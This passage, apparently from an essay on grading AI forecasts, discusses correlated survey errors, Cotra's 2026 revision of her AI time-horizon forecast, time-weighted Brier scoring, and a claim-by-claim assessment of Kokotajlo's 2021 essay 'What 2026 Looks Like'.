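With 421 forecasters and seven numerical questions, a survey appears to contain a great deal of evidence. But all the forecasters faced the same seven outcomes. The outcomes are also related, since scores on different benchmarks tend to rise together. If n forecasting errors have an average correlation r, they contain about as much information as

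n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent errors. With five benchmarks and a correlation of 0.7, that is 5 / 3.8, or about 1.3. The true correlation is unknown and may be lower, since the survey's participants overestimated SWE-bench and underestimated Cybench. In Todd's comparison, though, nearly all the errors went in the same direction and probably had the same cause, so they are close to one large surprise. Repeated surveys over many years, including some slow ones, would be much more informative than extra questions about the same year.

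### When to revise a forecast

On 14 January 2026, Cotra predicted that the best AI system would have a time horizon of about 24 hours at the end of 2026, with a middle 60% range of 15 to 40 hours. She is a good forecaster, having come third in the AI Digest survey. At the time, the best measured system, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours. Extending the trend since 2019 gave a little under 20 hours by December, but she forecast a higher number because recent progress had been faster.

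Within weeks, METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. On 5 March Cotra wrote that her forecast was already much too low and that she now expected more than 100 hours.

Revising the forecast was clearly right. From 12 hours in February, the horizon would reach about 32 hours in December even if it doubled only every seven months, and about 82 hours if it doubled every 3.6 months. To pass 100 hours, it would have to double roughly every 3.3 months, so her new forecast assumed very fast progress.

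The 12-hour estimate was also very uncertain. Starting from 5.3 hours, the bottom of METR's interval, the slow trend would have reached only about 14 hours, below Cotra's original forecast. So she also considered how many of METR's longest tasks the model could do, and reports of agents that had written a web browser and a compiler. A forecaster who sees one surprising score should probably look for other evidence, and revise sharply if it agrees.

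The FrontierMath forecasts show the opposite risk, of revising too far. After o3 scored surprisingly high, people's forecasts went from too low to somewhat too high because they treated an abrupt jump as the start of a faster trend. The new forecasts were still closer to the outcome than the old ones.

It isn't clear which of Cotra's forecasts will turn out better, because METR had introduced new, harder tasks by the time Kinniment and colleagues reported horizons of up to 27 hours in November. That result seems to favor her January forecast, but her forecast of 100 hours referred to tasks like the old ones. She had warned in March that METR might struggle to make enough long tasks to keep measuring progress until December. A forecast of this kind needs to specify the set of tasks and how the forecast will be judged if the set changes.

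Forecasters should publish a revision as a new forecast and leave the old one in place. A grader can then average the Brier scores, weighting each by how long the forecast stood. Suppose someone gives an event a 20% chance for nine months and then 90% for the last three, and the event happens at the end of the year. Her score is (9 × 0.64 + 3 × 0.01) / 12, or 0.48. If only the last forecast counted, she would get 0.01, and forecasters would have a reason to wait until December to publish.

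### Grading a story

Some estimates are written as stories. In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, Kokotajlo published "What 2026 Looks Like", an essay that describes each year from 2022 to 2026. He reviewed it with the journalist Clara Collier in an interview titled *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier, 2026). Collier found the essay "frighteningly accurate".

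A long story is very likely to be wrong somewhere. If it has 20 steps and each has an independent 90% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is 12%. Kokotajlo says he was never confident in every detail. A fair grader would therefore judge each claim separately, checking whether the event happened, whether it happened on time, and whether it happened for the reason the author gave.

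| Claim in the 2021 essay | Did it happen? | Timing | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI agents use computers and browse the web in 2025 | Yes | Right | Wrong: he expected training on games |
| The United States and China fight over chip restrictions in 2024 | Yes | Two years too late | Not assessed |
| The chip shortage eases in 2024 | No, it got worse | – | He expected new factories sooner |
| AI propaganda drives political groups onto separate technologies by 2026 | Mostly no | – | Wrong as far as anyone can tell |
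| AI assistants become widespread in 2026 | Yes | Right | Partly wrong: he expected them to play video games with users |

Several of these verdicts are uncertain. Kokotajlo says his predictions about chip factories were not precise enough to grade properly. The propaganda claim is worded clearly enough, but only the people who run fake accounts know how much influence they have, and they don't publish their results. Kokotajlo thinks the effect could be negligible or as large as he predicted. Another claim was that a popular post on the forum LessWrong would turn out to be mostly AI-written. The only evidence in the interview is that neither he nor Collier remembers one, though a grader with more time could search the forum.

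Collier's questions kept Kokotajlo from being the only judge of his own work, but an interview is a friendly setting, and Kokotajlo chose which objections to accept. People also tend to reread old essays that turned out to be accurate. Many others probably wrote stories about 2026 that nobody has reason to look up, so one striking success is weaker evidence for the method than it seems. A fair test would require collecting many such stories in advance and grading them all.

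The prediction about agents is the most instructive because the event and the date were right but the reason was wrong. Kokotajlo expected companies to combine language models with game-playing AI by training them on games such as Diplomacy, in which players negotiate with each other. Companies did use the training method behind game-playing AI, but they applied it to language models with problems in mathematics, programming and web research. The prediction would get full marks if graded only on the outcome, but someone who relied on his explanation would have expected the new agents to be especially good at games and negotiation. They turned out to be strongest in mathematics and code.
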